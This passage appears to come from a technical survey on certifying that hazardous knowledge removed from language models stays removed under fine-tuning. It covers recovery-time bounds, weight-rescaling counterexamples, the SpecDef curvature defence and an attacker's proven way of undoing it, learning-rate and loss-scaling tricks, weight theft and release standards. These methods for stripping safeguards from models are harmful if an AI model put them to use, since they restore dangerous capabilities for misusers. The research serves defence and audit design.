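Existing figures for how much fine-tuning a removal method withstands come from attacks that people have run. They support the tested claim that those attacks failed. A proved claim would be that no attack in a defined class, including untried ones, succeeds in fewer than a given number of steps.

Claims that a model resists fine-tuning have held up poorly, and TAR is only one example. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing open-weight safeguards, cites a review by Casper and co-authors. According to the review, papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps against outside testers.

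*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) interleaved training on filtered text with steps that made models worse at medical text. To bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone. Counted in tokens, $\rho$ is therefore above 20, but a better attack could lower it.

### Recovery time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time as the first training step at which the attacker's loss falls to a threshold $\epsilon$. If $w_0$ stands for the released weights, $w_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps of attack $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the model's average error on the attacker's data, then

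$$T_\epsilon(w_0,a) = \min\{\,t : \mathcal{L}(w_t) \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

If the attack involves chance, the loss is an average over the possible runs. If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite. A certificate is then a number $N$, worked out from the released model, such that

$$N \le T_\epsilon(w_0,a) \quad \text{for every attack } a \text{ in the class } \mathcal{A}.$$

To define the class, the issuer has to specify which weights the attacker may train, the optimizer (the rule that turns each batch of examples into a change to the weights) and the step sizes. The definition counts only training steps, so changes the attacker makes to the weights beforehand don't count unless the certificate says how to count them. The definition is also stated in terms of loss, so the issuer would still have to show that a loss above $\epsilon$ means a test score below the certificate's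 threshold.

A certificate needs a lower bound on recovery time, but most theorems about training give only an upper bound, by showing that training will succeed within a certain number of steps.

### Why an absence of information is not enough

Rosati and colleagues show that a model with no information about a topic does not necessarily take a long time to learn it. Proof of removal is therefore not enough to prove slow recovery.

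Information here means mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The weights hold one bit of information about a coin toss if someone could read the result off them, and none if the weights would have been the same whichever way the coin fell.

For data filtering, the relevant quantity is the information the weights contain about the documents to be excluded. It is zero if the developer excluded all of them and they are statistically independent of everything else used in training. For unlearning, the relevant quantity is the information the model's internal values contain about the right answers. If it is zero, no classifier could use those values to predict the answers, which is a much stronger condition than the failure of the one simple classifier that RMU's designers tried.

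Their smallest counterexample has a single weight, $a$. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, the right answer $Y$ equals $X$, and the model outputs $aX$. The developer releases the model with $a = 0$, so it outputs 0 whatever the input and reveals nothing about the answer. Since $X^2 = 1$, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(aX - Y)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 .$$

At $a = 0$ the loss is ½ and its slope is $-1$. One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes $a$ to $0 - 1 \times (-1) = 1$, and the loss falls to zero. The recovery time is therefore one step for any threshold below ½. A certificate that covers this model and relies only on the absence of information can't guarantee a recovery time longer than one step.

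Recovery is quick because the input is already in a useful form and the model lacks only one number. A language model that knows ordinary biology well may be in a similar position with a hazardous branch of it, though real models lack far more than one number.

The attacker in this example also supplies the answers, since training needs at least one input with its correct label. In the terms used for fine-tuning services, the attack teaches the model the knowledge rather than uncovering it. Information removal still gives a guarantee against attackers without such data. Suppose a laboratory picks a door code at random and the code never appears in the training text. The weights then contain no information about the code, so no prompt, compression or fine-tuning on harmless data can extract it more reliably than guessing.

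A variant of the example shows that recovery time depends on the class of attacks. The model now outputs $abX$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights. If the developer releases it with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, one training step is again enough for recovery. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, the slope in both directions is zero, so ordinary training never moves the model and its recovery time is infinite. Both versions give the same outputs and hold no information about the answer. But the infinite recovery time protects the model only against people who change the weights solely by training, because setting $b$ to 1 by hand turns the second version into the first.

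The converse also fails, because a model can keep all the information about an example and still behave almost as if it had never seen it. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model trained on one harmful example and many harmless ones. Each harmless example that follows the harmful one shrinks the harmful example's effect on the weight, but the sign of the weight still reveals the answer exactly. The harmful example's position in training can therefore change the recovery time without changing how much information the model keeps. In their experiments with Pythia-160M, a small language model, recovery tended to be faster when the target material came later in training.

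### Changing the speed without changing the model

The other part of their argument concerns ways of rewriting a model's weights that leave its outputs as they were. Suppose a model multiplies its input by $uv$, so that only the product of the two weights matters. A version with $u = v = 1$ gives the same outputs as one with $u = 8$ and $v = \tfrac{1}{8}$. In training, however, the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight. With a small learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the product by about

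$$-\eta\,(u^2 + v^2)\,\mathcal{L}'(uv),$$

where $\mathcal{L}'(uv)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. The factor $u^2 + v^2$ is 2 for the balanced version and just over 64 for the other, which therefore learns about 32 times as fast at the same learning rate.

Transformers, the design behind most current language models, contain pairs of weight matrices that anyone holding the weights can rescale against each other in this way. Rescaling can't change how much information the model holds, because anyone could reverse it. If a certificate depends only on information, it must therefore give the same $N$ to every rescaled version. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of rescalings, then

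$$N \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} T_\epsilon\big(g(w_0), a\big),$$

so the certificate can promise no more steps than the fastest version needs. This limit does no harm if every version is slow, but the absence of information does nothing to ensure that.

In an experiment on BERT-Tiny, a very small model, Rosati and colleagues removed the model's ability to tell world news from business news and then retrained it. Relearning took 280 steps without rescaling and 25 with it. They tried three learning rates on each version and counted the best result, so the difference is not just due to a badly chosen rate, but they made this comparison only once.

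The same experiment raises a doubt about measured ratios. Without rescaling, the treated model took 252 steps on average over three runs, while a version that had never trained on the news task took 75. That would put $\rho$ above 3, as if removal had made the model harder to teach than the never-taught version. After rescaling, the treated model took 25 steps, which suggests that the apparent resistance came from the form of the weights. The never-taught version was an imperfect baseline, though, because it was much worse at recognising other kinds of news.

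### The test on the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues then rescaled weights in the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. The rescaling took one pass over part of the weights and needed no data or training. The team fine-tuned all the weights on 1,172 WMDP biology questions with their answers, in 293 steps of four questions each, and kept 100 other questions for testing.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions | Steps to reach 60% in training |
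|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The accuracies are measured at the end of training and averaged over three runs, and the step counts are medians. On the training questions, rescaling removed the entire 10.4-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Slowing down the unfiltered model even made it look more resistant than the filtered one, although nobody had removed anything from it.

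On the unseen questions, the filter's advantage fell from 14.7 points to 6.0. This comparison matters more for a certificate, because the attacker already had the answers to the training questions. With only 100 test questions, chance alone gives each score an uncertainty of about 5 points, so the remaining advantage could be real or close to zero.

The comparison also omits the unfiltered model rescaled to learn faster. By the paper's own argument, a fair ranking should compare the version of each model that is best for the attacker. If rescaling speeds up the unfiltered model as much as the filtered one, the filter's advantage returns. The experiment used only plain gradient descent at one learning rate, so a better rate might also have sped up the filtered model without rescaling.

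Rosati and colleagues show that preprocessing requiring little compute can remove or reverse the filter's advantage in these runs and within this budget. Their evidence does not establish their broader claim, made early in the paper, that the resistance O'Brien and co-authors found was "simply artifacts" of how the weights were stored. They did not repeat the much longer original attack, so its result in favour of filtering may still hold, but an auditor would now have to repeat that attack with rescaling before relying on that result.

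### Guarantees based on slow training

If missing information can't guarantee slow recovery, a proof has to deal with how training itself proceeds. The usual starting point is curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves. Suppose the loss in one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma z^2$, where $z$ is the distance from the best value and $\sigma$ is the curvature. A training step then gives

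$$z_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\sigma)\,z .$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ is above $2/\sigma$, the error grows with every step and training fails. High curvature in even one direction therefore forces the attacker to take small steps in every direction.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use this in a defence called SpecDef. It greatly magnifies what a few layers do in certain directions and adds layers that cancel the magnification, so the outputs stay the same. They prove that a developer can use this method to raise the highest curvature above any chosen level, provided the model's layers are suitably aligned. The attacker then has to use learning rates so low that training has practically no effect at the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

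To see whether earlier methods needed such a defence, they fine-tuned treated models at several learning rates, using AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Most of the models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average number of steps until the WMDP biology score passed 60%.

| Model | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untreated | 93 | 20 | 10 |
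| ELM | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | not within 510 | 30 | 23 |
| GradDiff | not within 510 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | not within 510 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | not given | not within 510 | 126 |

An auditor who tested RMU only at the lowest learning rate would have reported that it withstood 510 training steps, although an attack at a higher rate succeeded in 23. The filtered model resisted longest of the models at the highest rate, but tripling the learning rate turned a failed attack on it into a successful one. The filtered model also started from a different base model, so its comparison with the other rows is rough.

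SpecDef did much better in the same test. When the researchers applied it with a magnification of 10,000 to the model treated with ELM, every run at all five learning rates collapsed within about ten steps. They defined collapse as a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and counted it as a success for the defence. Before any attack, the model's scores on general tests had changed by at most about one point. Optimizers that take curvature into account did not get around the defence at high enough magnifications.

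The defence blocks harmless training as much as harmful training. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, had earlier described the approach as a lock on all further training. Developers who publish weights so that others can adapt them would lose a main reason for publishing. Some of the same researchers have since worked on guarantees limited to chosen data, in *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). Their later paper on information describes these guarantees, too, as holding under specified assumptions about the attack.

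Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows about a defence of this kind can undo it. Let $M$ be the largest magnification in any of the model's $n$ layers. By adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers, the attacker can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}.$$

For $M$ = 1,000,000 and $k = 3$, this leaves a magnification of 100. The developer can make $M$ a thousand times larger with almost no effort, but the attacker needs only a few more layers to counter this.

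The researchers measured how undoing the magnification affected the size and training speed of a 360-million-parameter model with all its layers defended. Undoing a magnification of 100,000 made the model about four times as large, and undoing one of 10 million made it about ten times as large. In the largest case, a training step took 7.5 seconds, up from 2.7. That might discourage a hobbyist, but the researchers conclude that such defences offer little protection against well-resourced attackers. They recommend the defences mainly for preventing accidental removal of safeguards.

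### Steepness matters as well as curvature

Some earlier proofs relied on the condition number $\kappa$, the highest curvature divided by the lowest. A large $\kappa$ weakens the standard guarantee of progress. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weak guarantee does not prove slow training, because an attacker may make far more progress than is guaranteed.

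A loss with two weights shows the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1000\,u^2 + v^2).$$

Here $\kappa$ is 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.001, which suits the steep direction, a model released at $u = 1$, $v = 0$ reaches zero loss in one step, while a model released at $u = 0$, $v = 1$ needs about 350 steps to halve its loss. The condition number is the same in both cases, but the slope at the starting point is 1,000 in the first and 1 in the second.

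Nguyen and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound on the remaining loss that depends on steepness too. The bound is the initial loss, reduced at each step by a factor that depends on $\kappa$, minus an amount that grows with the squared slopes along the way. To keep this bound high, a developer needs a large $\kappa$ and a plateau, a region around the released weights where the loss on the forbidden topic is nearly flat. Nguyen and colleagues train for both with their method, BECON, and report that it makes unlearned models more resistant to relearning.

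The proof assumes that the attacker uses gradient descent with a learning rate below $2/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the highest curvature of the loss. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, which would give it a single lowest point. A transformer's loss normally has more than one, because the best weights can be rescaled into different weights that are just as good. The theorem can therefore guide the design of a defence, but it does not certify a real language model.

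### Which kinds of access fit the assumptions

For a closed model, a proof based on information could work, since users can't train the model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues note that their result doesn't affect information bounds on what a model reveals without further training. But such a proof assumes that the removed knowledge is independent of the knowledge left in the model. Unlike a random door code, hazardous biology can partly be inferred from what is left, as in the tiger example, so a developer could perhaps prove only that a model can't reveal particular arbitrary facts that were never in its training data.

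A fine-tuning service comes closest to meeting the assumptions about training, because the provider chooses the optimizer and can cap the learning rate. In the one-weight example, fixing the learning rate at 0.001 raises the recovery time from one step to a proved minimum of 1,956 steps to reach a loss of 0.01, with the same model and attacker's data.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on part of a small language model. They released versions that contained no information about the answers and differed only in the scale of some fixed weights, then trained them all at the same learning rate. One version recovered in a single step, a version at one fiftieth of that scale needed about 306 steps, and versions at still smaller scales did not recover within 500. But for any scale above zero, raising the learning rate by the right amount restored the fast recovery exactly,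 so the barrier lasts only if the person trying to recover the knowledge cannot set the learning rate.

A provider could also build a guarantee on distance. If it uses plain gradient descent and shortens every gradient to a length of at most $c$, one step moves the weights by at most $\eta c$. If every set of weights within a distance $r$ of the original still has a loss above $\epsilon$ on the forbidden topic, then

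$$T_\epsilon \ge \frac{r}{\eta c}.$$

This holds whatever the customer uploads, including the Wikipedia text that undid RMU. The distance $r$ is close to Yan and co-authors' measure of resistance to relearning. The provider would have to count steps across successive jobs and prohibit other optimizers, because Adam, for example, could move a large model much farther in one step.

To find a safe $r$, suppose that the loss has a slope of $s$ at the original weights and a curvature of at most $K$ everywhere nearby. Moving a distance $r$ can then lower the loss by at most

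$$s\,r + \tfrac{1}{2} K r^2 .$$

In an invented example, the attacker needs to lower the loss by 1, with $s = 0.1$ and $K = 10$. The weights have to move at least 0.437, which takes at least 43,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and with $c = 1$. If $K$ is 1,000, the guarantee falls to about 4,460 steps. High curvature weakens this guarantee because the provider already limits the step size, although SpecDef depends on high curvature. A plateau suits a fine-tuning service, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues expect simple flattening to fail for open weights, where the attacker can respond with larger steps.

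Establishing $K$ is the hard part for a large language model. The limit has to hold at every point within the distance, so checking only a sample of points would be a test rather than a proof. The guarantee also covers only the questions and wording used to measure the loss, so the customer might still find a prompt that works better. The cap on distance applies to honest customers too, so their tasks must be learnable within it.

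Until someone solves these problems, fixed training settings are more useful for making tests informative than for proofs. At the lowest learning rate in the sweep, 510 steps raised TAR's biology score only from 29.0% to 30.7%, while the untreated model's score rose above 60% in 93 steps. If a service enforced that rate, an auditor could certify it based on such tests, provided they also covered the other data and settings that customers may use.

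A publisher of weights can't fix any of these settings. The person who downloads the model chooses the optimizer and the learning rate, and can rescale the weights, add layers or edit them directly. A lower bound proved for plain gradient descent remains true for that method, but it does not limit what that person can do. For security against such attackers, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest looking instead at methods such as encryption that permits only certain computations, or hardware that checks what is running. With those methods, a user might hold a copy of the model without being free to change it, so the model would no longer have open weights in the sense used here.

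## Access between the three modes, and access that changes after certification

Many releases don't exactly fit any of the three deployment modes. A customer may control the training of a model that never leaves the provider's computers, or keep a copy of the weights inside hardware that prevents anyone from reading them. The issuer has to work out what the customer can do and apply the narrowest standard that covers all of it.

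| Form of access | What the customer can do | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service with control of training | Train the model in many ways, then prompt it | Fine-tuning, with a larger budget |
| Weights licensed to named customers | Anything | Open weights |
| Customer's own premises, with locked hardware | Send prompts | Closed, as long as the lock holds |
| Some layers on the user's device | Change those layers, and perhaps reconstruct the rest | Open weights, unless reconstruction is costly |
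| Staged release | More at each stage | The standard for the current stage |

### Services that hand over the training

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service called Nova Forge that lets customers do much more than ordinary fine-tuning. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, customers can start from a checkpoint saved early, midway or late in the training of Amazon's Nova models and mix their own data with Amazon's. They can also use their own software, such as chemistry tools that rate molecular designs, to score the model's answers, and train the model on those scores. The finished model runs on AWS's computers, and the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group notes that AWS's documentation describes no way to export the weights.

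Customers train the model but never hold its weights, so the fine-tuning standard applies, but the certificate has to cover every checkpoint on offer. If a developer unlearns a topic at the end of training, the earlier checkpoints still contain the knowledge, and a customer who starts from one of them doesn't need a recovery attack. Data filtering avoids this if the developer filters the data in every phase. The provider could also remove the knowledge after the customer's training, but a stored weight change computed for the finished model may not work on a model trained from an early checkpoint.

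Thinking Machines' *Tinker* gives customers even more control. They write the training loop and the loss function, and the company runs the computation. The service trains adapters for open-weight models. Customers can download the trained adapters, so the open-weight standard applies, as it already did to the base model.

If a provider offered the same control over a closed model without the download, the fine-tuning standard would apply, but a cap on the learning rate would protect less. Under plain gradient descent, a customer who multiplies the loss by $k$ makes every step $k$ times as large:

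$$w - \eta\,\nabla\big(k\,\mathcal{L}(w)\big) = w - (k\eta)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(w).$$

With $k = 100$, a learning rate capped at 0.00001 has the same effect as one of 0.001. The provider would have to limit the length of each step instead, and the certificate should state that limit.

### Weights on a customer's premises

Some customers run a closed model on their own computers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that it was running OpenAI's o3 on its supercomputer Venado, which is on a classified network. Researchers from two other national laboratories share the machine, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes two ways Google offers its Gemini models for customers' data centres. In one, the models run on Google-supplied hardware that is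 fully disconnected from outside networks. In the other, they run on the customer's hardware, with software that Google manages.

The standard depends on whether the customer can read the weights, which is not clear from the Los Alamos announcement. If they can, the open-weight standard applies even if a licence forbids them to change the model, because licence terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. An issuer could assume a smaller attack budget for a few vetted licensees than for the general public. But anyone with access to a licensee's copy could leak it, and a single leak would make the model available to everyone.

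If the hardware prevents customers from reading the weights, the closed standard can apply. Confidential computing, for example, keeps a model encrypted in memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine while it runs. Google Cloud advertises this protection for Gemini on customers' premises, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) argues that such hardware is currently the only practical way to protect a running language model. But it may not be enough against the owner of the building, since *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to the device can still recover the weights from its memory.

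The protection is weaker on phones and laptops. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) explains that the secure part of an ordinary device is too small and slow to run a whole language model. Designers therefore scramble the weights before passing them to the unprotected part, and call the scheme secure after showing that a few obvious ways to unscramble them fail. A removal certificate that relies on such a scheme also leaves other ways of unscrambling the weights untested.

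Casper and colleagues expect locking models to particular hardware to be useful for safety in niche applications at best. They also consider homomorphic encryption, which would let users run a model without decrypting it. Existing tools can handle models with tens of millions of weights, less than a thousandth as many as gpt-oss-120b has.

Even with perfect hardware, a disconnected model is harder to monitor and repair than a hosted one. The provider may never learn that a customer has found a prompt that recovers the removed knowledge, and someone has to bring any repair to the site. An issuer should therefore assume a larger budget of prompts than for a hosted model.

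### Models split between user and server

A developer can also put some of a model's layers on the user's device and keep the rest on a server. A user with the last layers can retrain or prune them. A user with the first layers can send the server activations that no text would produce. Users may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers from what the server returns. Casper and colleagues report that this is easy when the hidden part is small, but that nobody understands well how the effort required grows with the model's size and the share that is hidden. Until someone measures this for a given model, the open-weight standard is the safe choice.

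In the design described in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), all the weights stay on the server. Only steps that use no weights, such as picking the next word, take place in a protected environment that keeps the user's text private. As with a closed model, the user has no weights to train, but some of those steps process activations between layers, and changing activations can bring back suppressed knowledge. The issuer would have to confirm that users can't alter these activations, or include such changes in the permitted operations.

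### Staged release

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can first give a small group access, then open a text interface, and perhaps offer fine-tuning. The certificate must meet each stage's standard before that stage begins. The early stages can also provide evidence about the later ones, because the developer can watch how people attack the model while changes are still possible.

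Casper and colleagues expect developers to leave fine-tuning data mostly unrestricted during such a trial so that they can see realistic misuse. They add that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their data. But someone who expects to download the weights in three months has a good reason to save their best attack until then, so an uneventful trial is weak evidence that the model will meet the open-weight standard. A successful attack during the trial is more informative, and the developer can still cancel the release of the weights.

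This works only if the developer has not already promised the last step for a fixed date. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model further only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

### New features and newly published relatives

A certificate can also go out of date while the model stays the same. If a provider adds web search, a longer context or fine-tuning, users can do things that the auditor never tested. The certificate is still true of the service the auditor tested, but users now have a different one.

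Testing each new feature alone would miss attacks that combine it with older ones. The auditor can instead test the service with every feature switched on, because attackers can ignore features they don't need. A provider that expects to add search within a year could have the model certified with search from the start. If a provider withdraws a feature, as OpenAI is doing with fine-tuning, the certificate stays valid.

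Removing a filter widens access. Nova Forge customers can adjust the safety and content moderation settings of their models, according to AWS's announcement. If a certificate for such a system relied on those settings, it would have to hold under the loosest ones a customer can choose.

Access to a different model can also matter. If a developer publishes the version from before unlearning, users of the closed model can run Yuan and co-authors' prompt search against it, even though they have gained no new operations on the closed model itself. The certificate should therefore name the related models assumed to stay private. AWS lets Nova Forge customers use new models before their wide release, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, so the certificate should also state the order in which the provider is assumed to open its models.

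### Whether to assume theft

A provider can control which features it adds, but it can't be sure of preventing theft of the model's weights. The most detailed public framework for judging how well a developer protects its weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

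| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In mid-2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on SL4, but stressed that this was a personal estimate and that no developer had stated it publicly. If the estimate was right, most of these developers could not count on stopping a state's intelligence service.

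By mid-2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The two were a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. This count may miss some thefts, since many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

These facts support certifying closed models as if someone will steal them. A thief can do whatever the downloader of an open model can. The risk of theft also grows over time. If the chance is 5% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cumulative chance is 14% after three years and 40% after ten. Retiring the model does not end the risk as long as the provider keeps a copy.

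The argument against always assuming theft is mainly about cost, because an issuer would then hold every closed model to the open-weight standard. Data filtering has come closest to that standard, but a developer would have to retrain an existing model to use it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Vaccine researchers would also lose a capable model that a closed service could have offered them after checking who they were.

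Removal may also do little against the groups most likely to steal a model. A group that can defeat SL3 security can probably also collect the scientific papers and hire biologists, so it could teach the knowledge to a model that never had it. This argument is weaker for insiders, who may have access to the model but lack the other resources, and for thieves who publish what they took.

The choice can be written as a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the chance of theft while the weights exist, $H_s$ the expected harm if the thief gets a model with suppressed knowledge, $H_r$ the expected harm if the knowledge is really absent, and $K$ the extra cost of meeting the open-weight standard. Assuming theft is justified when

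$$p\,(H_s - H_r) > K .$$

With $p$ at 10% and $K$ at $100 million, real removal would have to reduce the expected harm from a theft by more than $1 billion. That is plausible for a model that could seriously help someone cause a pandemic, but not for one that only answers exam questions. The formula includes only the harm that removal prevents, because a thief could misuse even a filtered model in other ways.

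A developer can also reduce $p$ by improving security, but this is expensive too. RAND's benchmark for SL4 requires four independent layers of security and specialised hardware for every external connection to the weights. SL5 requires eight layers, and the weights must be stored on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve users. Some of this work could take years.

The experts also disagreed about how much protection such measures provide. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They argued heatedly about limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which gives the provider time to notice. But a busy service may need to send data to its customers faster than that.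 An auditor can check that a developer has taken the measures for a given level, but cannot derive a reliable value of $p$ from them.

On balance, it seems better to make the certificate conditional on the weights staying private than to assume theft for every model. The certificate would state this condition, the security level an auditor has confirmed, and how much knowledge a thief could recover. This adds little work, because the auditor of a closed model should run tampering tests anyway. A regulator could then require real removal if the model is dangerous enough or its security poor enough.

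The issuer should not assume that the removal method will stay secret either. A later RAND report extends the security levels to algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how developers build their models. These are harder to protect than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. If a removal works only while attackers don't know the method, one former employee could enable them to undo it by revealing that method.

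### Failures that no one can repair

If knowledge removal fails in a hosted model, the provider can repair or withdraw the model. This limits the damage, but users keep what they have already learned. Copies of an open model stay in use even if the issuer withdraws the certificate, so the removal has to withstand future attacks as well as current ones.

Suppose that the cost of the cheapest attack falls by a factor $f$ each year, as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. For an attack to cost at least $B$ after $t$ years, its cost at release has to be

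$$C_0 \ge B f^{\,t}.$$

For a closed model, $t$ is the time it takes to discover and repair a failure. For an open model, it is the time until nobody could do much harm with the model. If the cost halves every year ($f = 2$) and $B$ is $10,000, a closed model that the provider can repair within a month needs a starting cost of about $10,600. An open model that has to hold for five years needs $320,000. The rate is invented, but the gap would be large for any rate near it.

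The measured starting cost may also be too high, because outside testers have often found cheaper attacks than a defence's designers did. An issuer who allowed a factor of ten for this would require $3.2 million. The attack on the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* cost about $100 in computation, so even with $50,000 added for the papers, those models would fall far short of that. On these assumptions, no open model tested so far could get a five-year certificate based on cost alone.

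A five-year margin may be too strict, because people switch to newer models. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. If better open models with the same knowledge will be available, an attack on an old one matters less. But if newer models have had the knowledge removed more thoroughly, an attacker has a reason to keep the old one.

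Open release lets outside researchers study the model freely, so they may find its weaknesses sooner. Their findings help the developer with the next model, but the developer can't repair copies that people already have. The EU's voluntary code of practice, as Özcan and colleagues describe it, encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release.

### Two certified models used together

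A certificate for a single model can also miss what someone could do with two. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) showed that outputs from a well-safeguarded closed model can help train an open model to do harmful tasks.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the threshold is 35% and that permitted attacks recover at most 31% from the closed model and 33% from the open one. Both models pass, but a user who trains the open model with help from the closed one might still reach 45%. The two passes do not rule this out if the auditor tested each model by itself.

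The closed model's certificate can remain true, because it limits only what that model reveals about the named topic. The open model's certificate is at risk. Its standard has always permitted the combined attack, because it allows training on any text, including text from other models. But much of the protection from data filtering depends on the training text being scarce and expensive, and a capable closed model may supply a cheap substitute.

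The minimum recovery cost of an open model can therefore fall because another company releases a better closed one. The ratio $\rho$ may hardly change, since help from the closed model also lowers the cost of teaching a model that never had the knowledge. To estimate the recovery cost properly, the auditor of an open model would have to let the test attackers use the closed services available at the time, and repeat the estimate as those services improve. If a new estimate shows that the closed services are lowering this cost, a regulator can still ask their providers to change them.

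## How a certification standard could scale with access

No official standard exists for removal certificates, but European and American guidance already links the safeguards a model needs to how its developer releases it. An issuer could build on that guidance and on two older computer security standards.

### What the EU code and the US draft ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to do this. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a developer who follows the code complies with the Act.

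The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on dangerous capabilities, has several rules that an issuer could use:

- Under Measure 5.1, safeguards have to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking (prompts that get around a safeguard), and how robust they must be depends partly on how the developer releases the model.
- Under Commitment 6, the developer has to protect the weights from theft until it publishes or deletes them.
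- Under Measure 7.2, the developer has to state the foreseeable conditions in which its case for release would no longer hold.
- Under Measure 7.6, a developer that materially changes what the model can do, for instance by giving it more tools, has to finish a new assessment before the change reaches the market.

These rules cover the permitted operations and the changes that should end a certificate, but they provide much less guidance on the budget and the threshold. CSET notes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although they have to set the level in advance.

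The code comes closest to setting a budget in its rules on theft, which describe a typical outside attacker as about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. People who retrain models need other skills, but an issuer could describe them by the same measures of team size, experience, time and money. The code also requires testers to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, yet it gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. Testers may therefore have only about a month to reproduce what attackers could do in several.

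The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers have a red team (people hired to attack the model) try to get past the safeguards. Practice 4.2 suggests considering every level of access, from a limited interface to the weights, and finding the lowest one at which the team succeeds.

In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST invited comments on the second draft of the guidelines until March 15, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* tracks the draft and lists no step after that consultation closed, so NIST may never have finished the guidelines.

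Practice 4.2 can be turned directly into a grade. Let $O_1$, $O_2$ and $O_3$ be the operations open to users of a closed model, a fine-tuning service and open weights, with budgets $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$ that grow in the same order. The lowest level at which an attack succeeds is

$$i^{*} = \min\Big\{\, i \;:\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(O_i,B_i)} s_T\big(a(M)\big) > \tau \Big\}.$$

The model qualifies for every level below $i^{*}$. If prompting fails and fine-tuning succeeds, $i^{*}$ is 2 and the model qualifies only as a closed model. A red team can only put an upper limit on $i^{*}$, because a better team might succeed with less access.

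Another recommendation in the same practice is to give a red team extra access to the model to make up for having less time or money than a real attacker. This helps testers learn whether an attack is possible at all, but it could confuse this measurement. If a team succeeds only after receiving the weights as compensation, a patient attacker still might not need them. The auditor would have to test separately whether an attack is possible and what access it requires.

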